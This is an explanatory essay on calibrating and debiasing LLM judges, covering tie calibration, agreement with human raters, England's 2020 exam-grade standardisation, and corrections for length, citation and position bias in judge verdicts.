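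On both tasks, the share of ties moved closer to the truth and overall accuracy rose. But on the factuality task, the calibrated judge picked the better answer in only 34% of the pairs that had one, down from 81%. It usually called these pairs ties, so it also picked the worse answer less often (3%, down from 15%). A judge that called every pair a tie would have been right on 53% of the factuality items, almost as many as the calibrated judge. The calibrated judge had a larger lead on the other tasks. On the one that tests whether responses stay focused on the question, for example, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for calling every pair a tie.

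Whether the gain on factuality is useful depends on how the judge is used. The calibrated judge may be preferable for avoiding the worse answer, but anyone who has to find the better of two answers would lose most of the judge's correct choices.

The fitted numbers also don't always work for another task, even one with a similar label distribution. Ties make up about half of the labels in the factuality task and in most other tasks from the same benchmark, but a calibration fitted on factuality worked poorly for those other tasks. Whether a calibration transfers depends on how the judge's votes relate to the labels, which a histogram of the labels doesn't show.

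### Similar distributions without agreement

If similar distributions were a sign of agreement, judges whose score distributions were closer to the human one should also agree with humans more on individual items. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides data to check this. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Choi and colleagues apply it to judges by treating the quality of a response as the ability and four slightly different versions of the judge's prompt as the questions. The statistical model estimates each response's quality as the judge perceives it and how sharply each prompt separates good responses from bad ones.

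The researchers then use the Wasserstein distance to compare the judge's quality estimates with estimates from human ratings. For two equally long lists of numbers, this is the average gap between numbers in the same position after both lists are sorted. The distance between 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 is 1, while the distance between 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 is zero because the lists are identical once sorted.

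For GPT-4o, the distance was 0.55 when it rated the factual consistency of summaries and 0.39 when it rated the visual quality of edited images. By this measure, its image ratings were closer to the human ones. But its scores correlated at 0.61 with human scores on the summaries and at only 0.07 on the images.

Choi and colleagues report both measures for 20 criteria. For GPT-4o, the correlation between distance and item-level agreement with people is −0.31 over all 20 criteria, in the expected direction. Over the 14 text criteria it is 0.04, so distance was practically unrelated to agreement there.

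*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of reshaping scores. The study used 42 judges, including fine-tuned versions of the same models, on questions and answers in Indian languages. It treated the scores for all items as a vector and measured the angle between the judge's vector and the human vector. For a single criterion, the angle is arccos |r|, so a correlation of 1 gives 0°, 0.5 gives 60° and 0 gives 90°. Shifting and stretching the scores leave this angle unchanged. Quantile mapping can change it a little, because it can alter the gaps between scores, but mapping the judges' scores onto the human histogram moved the average angle by at most 0.31° on any criterion.

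Five of the judges rated answers that three people had also rated independently. This allows a comparison of the agreement between judges and people with the agreement among the people:

| Criterion | Judges' spread relative to human spread | Correlation, judge and human | Correlation, two humans | Correlation, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.73 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.356 |
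| Hallucinations | 0.78 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.349 |
| Task quality | 0.69 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.530 |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the judges reached 58% and 66% of the human level of agreement. On task quality, which raters could check against stated requirements, they reached 88%, even though their scores varied least on this criterion. On the subjective criteria, the judges also agreed with one another about as well as people did, so using other judges' scores as the target would risk matching a preference that the judges share and people don't.

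Training gave similar results. On a set of health questions, the scores from three open models were on average 0.32 times as widely spread as the human scores before training, and 1.08 times as widely spread after fine-tuning followed by preference training. But the average angle to the human scores, now measured over four criteria together, fell only from 87.7° to 87.1°. Randomly shuffled scores give about 88.8°. At most 3.5% of the change in any model's scores was in the direction of the human scores.

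The average correlation rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. If the judges had the right average score, the error formula above implies that this training raised their squared error from about 1.05 to about 1.9 times the human variance. This is a rough estimate from averages over several models and criteria, but it shows how much a wider spread can increase the error when the correlation is this low.

Putting human-rated examples in the prompt of one trained model worked better, raising its correlation to 0.184. Rescaling a comparable trained model's scores with up to 160 human-rated items reached only 0.144, and rescaling with 40 or fewer lowered the correlation. Unlike rescaling, which only adjusts the score, examples can change how the model judges an answer. A correlation of 0.184 is still weak, and the researchers tried putting examples in the prompt with only one family of models.

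### How pooled labels hide disagreement

The distribution of human scores also depends on how one combines the ratings. Many benchmarks reduce several ratings to a *pooled label*, such as the median. An item that three people rate 1, 3 and 5 then gets the same label as an item that all three rate 3. A histogram of pooled labels therefore tends to be narrower than a histogram of individual ratings, and a judge whose scores match one usually won't match the other.

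He and colleagues examined three software engineering benchmarks, in which people had rated code summaries, messages describing code changes, and the readability of code. Raters disagreed noticeably on more than a third of the items for every criterion. All six raters of the messages agreed on how well a message described the change in only 8.5% of cases.

Pooling can also make a judge look better than people. On messages where raters disagreed about how well the writer had explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's agreement with the median of six ratings was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But GPT-4 had an easier target, because the median is less noisy than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference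 was not statistically significant.

Choosing items because people disagreed on them adds another distortion, because it guarantees low agreement among those people but doesn't take the judge's scores into account. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human raters by 0.43. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. That rater seemed to beat the other two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code.

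When He and colleagues included all the items, the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion.

### When a matched histogram is enough

Matching a histogram works well when a judge already ranks items well and only its scale is wrong. Suppose two judges each score a random half of 1,000 essays, and one averages 4.2 while the other averages 3.1. Because the split was random, the two halves should be about equally good. Mapping both sets of scores onto the same histogram removes the difference in leniency, so that a 4 from one judge means about the same as a 4 from the other. Mapping also helps when a developer averages several judges' scores for the same essays, because otherwise the judge with the widest spread has the most influence. A developer who only wants to send the lowest-scoring tenth of one judge's essays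 to a human doesn't need the mapping, because the order is enough.

A small labelled sample can show whether scale is the main problem. Choi and colleagues plotted judges' quality estimates against human scores. For the coherence of summaries, the estimates rose steadily with the human scores for all seven judges, which suggests that rescaling could remove part of the difference. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose, and no increasing function can correct that.

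Matching does harm when the groups of items really differ. Suppose a developer replaces a chatbot whose answers average 3.0 with one whose answers deserve an average of 3.5. Mapping the new answers' scores onto the old histogram would set their average back to 3.0 and hide the improvement. An exam authority runs the same risk when it fits grades to past results, as England's did in 2020. To preserve the difference, the developer has to fit the map once, on the old chatbot's answers, and apply the same map to the new ones.

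## How England fitted exam grades to past results in 2020

In March 2020, the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. Students still needed grades for their GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and their A levels, usually taken at 18, which universities use to select applicants. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to judge their students, then fitted most of the grades to each school's past results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method in enough detail to work out how it affected individual students.

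Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved in each exam, and ranked all the school's students in each subject. Ofqual wanted the rankings because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades. The education secretary had told Ofqual that the distribution of grades should resemble that of earlier years.

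### The case for an adjustment

A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. The grades that teachers submitted were well above the previous year's results:

| | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Ofqual's calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C or above | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

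Ofqual interviewed more than 50 teaching staff, and almost all the teachers said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. They knew that every year some students have a bad day, but not which students would have had one in 2020. Each grade could therefore seem reasonable even though grades were too high overall.

Schools also predicted grades in different ways. Some gave teachers the school's past results as a starting point, while others collected predictions first and then lowered those that seemed too generous. A single national adjustment could have removed the average inflation, but students at lenient schools would have kept their advantage over students at strict ones, so Ofqual standardised each school separately.

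### From a school's past results to a student's grade

For A levels, the main calculation had four parts:

1. The exam boards pooled the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. Let c be the share of those students who achieved a certain grade or better.
2. They adjusted this share for differences in earlier exam results. Nationally, they sorted students into ten bands by average GCSE score and calculated how often students in each band reached each A-level grade. Applying these rates to the school's past students gives an expected share p, and applying them to its current students gives q.
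3. They used the teachers' ranking to hand out grades in the predicted proportions.
4. They spread each school's students over a scale with 100 marks per grade, according to their rank and the predicted shares. They then set national grade boundaries on this scale so that the overall results matched a national prediction. Students closest to a boundary were the first to change grade.

The predicted share in the third step is

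P = c + r(q − p).

Here r is the share of past students with usable GCSE records or the share of current students with them, whichever is lower. If r is low, the prediction stays close to the school's past results.

In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past students got a B or better. Their GCSE results implied only 38.3%, and the current students' GCSE results implied 43.7%. With r = 0.89, the prediction for the current students is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%. The school has 35 students this year, so the top 17 get at least a B.

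The method was quantile mapping applied to one school at a time, using rankings instead of scores. The teachers' grades had no effect on the result, so a school could not gain by inflating them.

Small classes were an exception, because a few past results are a poor guide to the next few. The exam boards measured size by the harmonic mean of the current and past student numbers,

n = 2 / (1/current + 1/past).

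If n was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the distribution. Between 5 and 15, the teachers' distribution had a weight of (15 − n)/10. A school with 6 current and 18 past students had n = 9, so the teachers' distribution had a weight of 60%.

### A class of ten

Suppose a school has entered 30 students for an A level over three years and none of them got an A. All 30 had GCSE results in the sixth of the ten national bands. This year's class has nine students from the same band and one from the second-highest band, whom the teachers rank first. With 10 current and 30 past students, n is 15, which is just enough for the model to set the distribution alone. If every student has a GCSE record, the national rates in Ofqual's example give these predictions:

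| Grade | Past students at this grade or better | Adjustment for GCSE results | Predicted share | Students out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | +4.1 | 4.1% | 0 |
| B | 20% | +6.1 | 26.1% | 3 |
| C | 60% | +4.8 | 64.8% | 6 |
| D | 90% | +2.1 | 92.1% | 9 |
| E | 96.7% | +0.4 | 97.1% | 10 |

The class gets three Bs, three Cs, three Ds and one E. If all ten students had come from the sixth band, the class would have got two Bs. The top student's GCSE results therefore give the class a third B, which goes to the student ranked third. The top student also gets a B, since a predicted share of 4.1% is less than half a student in a class of ten.

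Now suppose we knew how everyone would have done in the exam:

| Rank | Exam result | Teachers' grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | C | B | B |
| 4, 5 and 6 | C | C | C |
| 7 | D | C | D |
| 8 and 9 | D | D | D |
| 10 | E | D | E |

The calculated grades are right for eight students and the teachers' grades for seven. The class's average calculated grade is exactly right, because the first student's grade is one too low and the third's is one too high. But the only student who would have got an A doesn't get one, so she could lose a university place.

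Her position corresponds to 496 marks and an A starts at 500, so she would still get her A if the national boundary fell by at least four marks. That would depend on the results of the whole country, since nobody had marked any of her work.

### Errors from the target and errors from the ranking

The ranking in this example is correct, so both errors come from the target. A target of one A, one B, four Cs, three Ds and one E would have given everyone the right grade.

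Even with that target, swapping the students ranked first and fourth would give a C to the one who deserved an A, and an A to the one who deserved a C. But ranking errors within the same grade are harmless. In Ofqual's class of 35, everyone from 9th to 17th place gets a B, so their order doesn't matter, while swapping the students in 17th and 18th place changes both their grades.

To estimate the model's accuracy, Ofqual used data from earlier years to predict the 2019 results and compared the predictions with the actual grades. There were no suitable teacher rankings for 2019, so Ofqual ranked students by their actual exam marks. It also made the predicted national totals match the actual ones. The test therefore measured how well the model predicted each school's grade distribution, but not the effect of errors in teachers' rankings.

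With this advantage, the model predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. It did the same in 12 of 22 GCSE subjects, and reached at least 99% in English language, English literature and mathematics. But within one grade is a lenient standard, and in the class of ten, all the calculated grades and all the teachers' grades meet it.

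The range Ofqual reported for exact grade matches was similar to the rate at which ordinary and senior examiners' marking leads to the same grade. That comparison assumes a perfect ranking of students, so the model's real accuracy in 2020 was probably lower.

The tests also revealed weaknesses in the targets. In GCSE English language, the model predicted smaller changes in schools' results between 2018 and 2019 than actually occurred, so it missed some of the real improvement and decline. Ofqual took the smaller predicted changes as a sign that standardisation would not widen gaps between groups of students. In A-level biology, the model was less accurate for schools with weaker past results, though Ofqual pointed out that the predictions were not biased against these schools.

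Nobody could test the 2020 rankings in the same way, because there were no exam marks to compare them with. Some rankings had to combine several classes, and some class teachers told Ofqual that they never saw the final version. For GCSE English language and mathematics, schools and colleges with more than 500 students could rank many of them in groups of ten.

### Who lost grades

Of the 718,276 A-level grades, the calculation lowered 39.1%, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by a single grade, but 3.5% of all grades, or about 25,000, fell by two or more.

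The share of grades at A or above still rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019, partly because small classes were graded wholly or in part on their teachers' grades, which were generous. Ofqual had considered grading larger classes more harshly to offset this, but decided that would be unfair to their students. The results therefore depended partly on class size. In German, 70% of schools had few enough students to use the teachers' grades alone, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 points. In mathematics, 9% of schools did, and the share rose by 0.8 points.

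The same effect appears among students who took both mathematics and further mathematics, a harder course that usually has smaller classes. The share of them who got a higher grade in further mathematics than in mathematics rose from 0.2% in 2019 to 3.1% in 2020.

There were also differences between types of school:

| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
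| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual noted that changes also differ between types of school in a normal year. But the gap between the largest and smallest changes, including a mixed category of other schools, was 4.4 points in 2020, up from 2.7 the year before. Class size probably explains part of this, because small classes are more common in independent schools than in large colleges.

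Differences between demographic groups changed less. The share of grades at A or above rose from 25.5% to 26.5% for female students and from 23.4% to 23.6% for male students. It rose from 16.4% to 17.7% for Black students and from 24.7% to 25.5% for white students. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. However, these figures compare group totals with earlier totals, and a method that fits grades to past results will tend to preserve existing gaps.

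### The search for outlying students

Before the results came out, Ofqual tried to find students like the one at the top of the class of ten. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes one search for students whose earlier exam results were unusual for their school and another for students whose teachers had given them grades that were unusual for their school. To count as an outlier, a student also had to be at or near the top of the ranking and have a calculated grade different from their teachers' grade.

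The first search flagged 0.4% of entries and the second 0.3%. These figures do not estimate how many students received a wrong grade, because the searches looked for only one kind of error and Ofqual described their thresholds as largely arbitrary. Ofqual also had no way to check whether the flagged students deserved better grades. GCSE results could not settle this, because their correlation with A-level results is typically only 0.57 to 0.71. Ofqual decided to leave such cases to appeals after the results came out.

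### The return to teachers' grades

Students received their calculated A-level grades on 13 August 2020. After a public outcry, Ofqual apologised and gave every student the higher of the calculated grade and the teachers' grade, for both A-levels and GCSEs. In the class of ten, this gives the top student her A back but also gives three others grades that are too high. Nationally, A-level results ended up slightly above the teachers' grades, because the 2.2% of students whose grades the model had raised kept the increase.

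Later evidence supports both the complaint that teachers were generous and the view that their grades were otherwise sound. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared the teachers' grades with the exam results of 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, but they were related to students' backgrounds, schools and earlier results in mostly similar ways. Earlier exam results were still by far the strongest predictor, and they predicted the teachers' grades slightly better than they had predicted exam grades. This could mean teachers ignored some of the luck involved in exams, or relied too heavily on students' past results.

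The evaluation also found that grades rose slightly more at independent schools and in small classes, and that A-level grades rose less at sixth-form colleges. Students in the most deprived areas also gained slightly more than others, perhaps because their grades had more room to rise. But apart from earlier exam results, the student and school characteristics in the analysis together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades. The increases varied more noticeably between subjects. Stratton and colleagues found larger increases in subjects with more coursework, and cite an earlier Ofqual analysis in which the ranking of subjects by difficulty changed more than it usually does from year to year.

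These findings suggest that much of the inflation was a general shift, which Ofqual could have reduced without tying each school's grades to its past results. The findings don't rule out large differences in leniency between schools, because much of the variation in grades remained unexplained and Stratton and colleagues could not tell whether this unexplained variation followed the same pattern as in earlier years. They also could not measure how many individual grades were right, because no student had both a teacher's grade and an exam result from that summer.

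## Removing the effect of length and presentation

Judges also respond to an answer's length, its use of lists and bold type, and whether it displays citations. Swapping the answers does not remove these preferences, so developers estimate how much such a feature contributes to a judge's verdicts and subtract it. After the correction, the verdicts should have no association with the feature, whereas other corrections aim for a particular share or histogram. This target is right only if the feature has no association with quality either.

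### Predicting verdicts at equal length

The best-known correction of this kind dates from 2024. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* describes a change to the AlpacaEval leaderboard, on which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A regression predicts how strongly the judge prefers the chatbot's answer:

log-odds = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term.

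The model term measures how well the chatbot does overall against the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less as the length difference grows. After fitting the regression, the leaderboard's operators set the length difference to zero and predict every verdict again. The average of these predictions is the length-controlled win rate.

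For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1 and the instruction term is 0. If the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length adds 0.76 and the log-odds are 0.36, which gives the chatbot a 59% chance of winning. At equal lengths, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

The correction made the leaderboard harder to game. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The regression has one quality term per chatbot, not one per answer, so it can help rank chatbots but can't show whether a particular long answer deserved to win.

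The regression can also attribute losses to length when the real cause is poor quality. Someone could exploit this by cutting a chatbot's weak answers down to a few characters and leaving the good ones at full length. The short answers would lose, and the predicted win rate at equal length would be far too high. The researchers tried this with answers from GPT-4 and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

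### The assumption in a reward model

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of individual responses. They fit a smooth curve to a reward model's scores to estimate the average reward at each length, then subtract that average from each response's score. Suppose a model gives a long response 4.0 and a short one 3.2, and responses of about those lengths average 3.9 and 2.8. The corrected scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the short response now scores higher.

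The method needs no labels, but it relies on the paper's explicit assumption that responses of different lengths have the same true quality on average.

Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models using RewardBench. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy in picking the better response rose by 3.1 points on average. The largest gain was 9.2 points, while five models became less accurate, the worst by about one point. Since RewardBench labels every pair, the average gain in accuracy is evidence about individual verdicts, and it suggests that much of what the correction removed was bias. It doesn't show that the assumption holds elsewhere. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that length affects verdicts by changing how much information a response contains, and readers often have good reason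 to want more information.

### Why comparisons can't separate quality from length

One might hope that enough verdicts would show how much of a judge's preference for long answers is bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that they can't. Their model is the Bradley-Terry model with two extra terms. If answer a comes first and answer b second,

log-odds that the judge picks a = θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ.

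Here θ is an answer's quality, and x is one of its features. For example, x could be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The coefficient c is then the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the answer in the first slot.

For any number d, if we add d times x to the quality of every answer and subtract d from c, the quality difference changes by d(xₐ − x_b) and the elaboration term changes by −d(xₐ − x_b). The log-odds stay the same for every pair, so both versions of the model predict the same verdicts.

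Take an elaborate answer A and a terse answer B, and a judge without position bias that picks A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. At least three stories fit:

| Explanation | Quality of A | Quality of B | Preference for elaboration | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better and the judge is unbiased | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The answers are equally good | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A is worse | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

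Asking the judge about A and B another thousand times would only measure the 1 more precisely. Adding more answers doesn't help either, because the quality of each new answer is also unknown.

The order effect doesn't have this problem. Swapping two answers changes their positions but not their quality, so judging a pair in both orders is enough to estimate κ, as in PriDe and DIAL.

Xu and colleagues point out that statisticians have long known about this kind of impossibility. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, deal with it by requiring that the part of an item's score not explained by its features have no linear relation to those features. This makes the solution unique, but it imposes the "no association" target as a condition. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that an item's score can absorb any feature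 that never changes for that item, and recommends using features that vary. The AlpacaEval regression can estimate φ because it treats the chatbot as the item, and a chatbot's answers vary in length. But this estimate relies on the assumption that, apart from the difficulty of the instruction, a chatbot's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

### How a number comes out anyway

Software that fits the model of Xu and colleagues still returns a single value of c, because the model includes a prior, which works like a penalty on large values of θ and c. Among all the stories that fit the verdicts equally well, the software returns the one with the smallest penalty. Let φ now stand for an answer's apparent quality, θ + cx, which the comparisons do reveal up to a constant. The result is

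c = λ Σ(φ − mean φ)(x − mean x) / [λ Σ(x − mean x)² + 1/τ²],

where λ sets the penalty on quality and 1/τ² the penalty on c. With the paper's usual settings of 1 and 0.1, the value for answers A and B is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, so most of the judge's preference counts as bias. If a developer raised the second penalty to 10, the value would be 0.5/10.5 = 0.05, and nearly all of the same preference would count as quality.

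The penalty on c matters less as the number of answers grows. If there are 30 answers and half are elaborate, the correction with its usual settings attributes about 99% of the association between apparent quality and elaboration to bias, so it does almost exactly what Fan and colleagues impose by rule.

Xu and colleagues checked the proof on 48 sets of verdicts from four real judges. They fixed c at a series of values, refitted everything else each time and compared how well the model fit the verdicts. The fit was the same to four decimal places at every value, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

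### Gains where elaboration is worthless

The correction can still work well if its assumption is true. To test this, Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 short overviews of the Moon from true and false statements. Quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half of the overviews also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content, distributed so that elaboration and quality were almost uncorrelated. Each set had exactly five overviews without a false statement, and the test was how many of those five appeared in the judge's top five. The correction helped five of the fifteen judges considerably:

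| Judge | Sets | Top-five recall, uncorrected | Top-five recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are individually statistically significant, because the other three judges had too few sets for the test to reach significance. Combining both display orders by majority vote left the average recall of these five judges at 0.61, as expected for a bias that doesn't depend on position. A simpler method, which removes the statistical effect of length from the finished scores, did as well as the full model (0.85 for both).

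Most of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, already found all five correct overviews, so the correction could not improve their recall. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly favored terse answers, and its recall fell from 0.93 to 0.87 after the correction. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, the correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79 because estimating an effect that isn't there adds noise.

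### Harm where length reflects quality

On SummEval, human raters tended to give longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length lowered recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, the correction lowered recall from 0.58 to 0.52.

Xu and colleagues used simulations to find the point where the correction stops helping. As the correlation between true quality and the feature rises, the benefit shrinks steadily and then turns into a loss. In their baseline simulation this happens at a correlation of about 0.5, but changing one setting at a time moved the point between 0.22 and 0.60:

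| Setting | Value | Correlation at which the correction starts to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's true preference for elaboration | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| | 1 | 0.50 |
| | 3 | 0.60 |
| Number of answers | 15 | 0.22 |
| | 30 | 0.50 |
| | 60 | 0.52 |

The first half of the table makes sense because a strongly biased judge has more bias to remove, so a correction can remove more real information before it does net harm. But a developer can't use these numbers as a threshold, because the judge's true preference and the correlation with true quality are unknown without labels.

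The choice of which feature to correct for matters too. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every pair with equal content, yet it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers that were longer because of either filler or completeness. Its Claude judge tended to reject the filler but picked the complete answer 96% of the time, and completeness affected the verdicts of all five. An apparent preference for length in such judges may be partly a preference for substance, which a correction based on word count would also remove.

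### Labels, paired versions and length limits

Labels can show whether a feature such as length is misleading. LLMBar is a benchmark of 419 pairs with human-checked answers, including some designed to make the worse answer look attractive. In one such group, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although it was better in only 13%. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to the labels, raised accuracy on held-out pairs in this group from 58% to 86%. On the ordinary pairs, where the judge preferred the longer answer about as often as that answer was better, accuracy barely changed, going from 94% to 93%.

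Fitting the correction takes many labels, but deciding whether to use it takes fewer. Xu and colleagues propose a check against a small set of trusted verdicts, from people or from a stronger judge. The developer switches the correction on only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. They ran this check 6,000 times for each number of labels, on sets where the correction helps and sets where it harms:

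| Trusted labels | Switched on where it helps | Recall where it helps | Wrongly switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 0.67 | 2 times |
| 10 | 34% | 0.70 | Never |
| 20 | 49% | 0.73 | Never |
| 40 | 59% | 0.76 | Never |

Ten labels were enough to avoid harm in these tests, although with only 60 separate sets, the true rate of harmful decisions could be as high as 6%. But even with 40 labels, the check missed about two in five useful corrections, and recall stayed below the 0.85 that the correction could have achieved. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own evaluation, but the decision can be reused for similar sets of answers.

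The other remedy needs no labels. A developer writes a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and asks the judge to compare them. The quality terms cancel, so the log-odds for the first slot are c + κ when the elaborate version comes first and −c + κ when it comes second. If the judge's log-odds are 1.3 and −0.7, then c is 1 and κ is 0.3. If this judge's preference for elaboration is the same for answers A and B, the second row of the earlier table is the right explanation, and A and B are equally good.

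In tests with 8 texts in two versions each, the best value of c in the range tested made the verdicts about 49,000 times as likely as the worst value did. With 40 texts, the evidence was far stronger. When the researchers ignored that the two versions of each text shared their content, every value of c again fitted the same verdicts equally well.

This design depends on the extra text being worthless, which it was in these experiments because the researchers wrote it that way. But if the longer version explains a difficult step that readers need, the calculation will count a justified preference for it as bias.

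Developers can also control the length of the answers before the judge sees them. Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each news summary and send it back for revision until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. Before this, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Afterwards it won 57%, and the average gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. The method requires no estimate of the judge's bias. However, repeated revision can change what a summary says, and the method is useless if the developer wants to evaluate the original answers.

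With length controlled, Zarei and colleagues tried to reduce the remaining position bias by having judges analyse each summary first and letting them declare a tie. This cut disagreement between the two display orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons. They picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%, compared with 37% to 73% when they analysed the summaries but could not declare a tie. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of those ties were right.

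### Telling a judge to ignore citations

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) collected human verdicts to answer this question for a different feature. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, tests how judges react to source labels, reference marks and quoted evidence. Its main pairs are based on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents.

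When one of two answers with the same content had added citations, GPT-5.5 preferred it in 86% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47%. Under strict instructions to ignore presentation, all three judges correctly declared a tie every time.

Two further sets of 100 pairs show what the same instructions do when the answers differ. Both answers reach the correct conclusion, but the one without citations is better argued. In the first set the gap is slight, and the two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in just one pair. In the second set the gap is moderate, because the cited answer leaves out a necessary step, and both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. Zhao and colleagues used five levels of instruction:

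- Level 0 asks for the better answer and allows ties.
- Level 1 adds that an answer should not win merely because it looks cited.
- Level 2 tells the judge to ignore citation format, length and polish unless they change the substance.
- Level 3 puts correctness first and allows completeness of support to break a tie.
- Level 4 requires a tie when both final answers are correct, even if one is better supported.

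The share of ties rose as follows:

| Judge | Quality gap | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Slight | 32.2% | 78.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Slight | 51.5% | 80.5% | 93.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Slight | 70.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Moderate | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Moderate | 0% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 28.5% | 89.0% |
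| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Moderate | 0.5% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Moderate | 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Moderate | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 57.0% | 48.0% |

The instructions worked for the slight gaps. At level 0, GPT-5.5 picked the worse but cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10%. The one-sentence warning at level 1 reduced all three rates to zero. Most of the new ties match the human verdicts, since at least one annotator called a tie on 96% of these pairs.

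Stricter instructions could hardly improve the verdicts on pairs with moderate gaps, and could make them worse, because at level 0 all five judges already picked the better answer at least 99.5% of the time, with or without citations. The ties at level 4 follow from the wording of its instructions, and Zhao and colleagues treat that level as a stress test. The ties at level 3 are harder to justify, because its instructions explicitly allow the judge to prefer the better-supported answer. Claude's ties at level 3 also had little to do with how close the answers were. It declared a tie in at least one presentation order on 42% of the pairs. People had called only 12% of those pairs ties, compared with 9% of all pairs.

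A developer who checked only for bias would miss this loss. If a judge calls every pair a tie, its verdicts have no association with citations, but it also has zero resolution.

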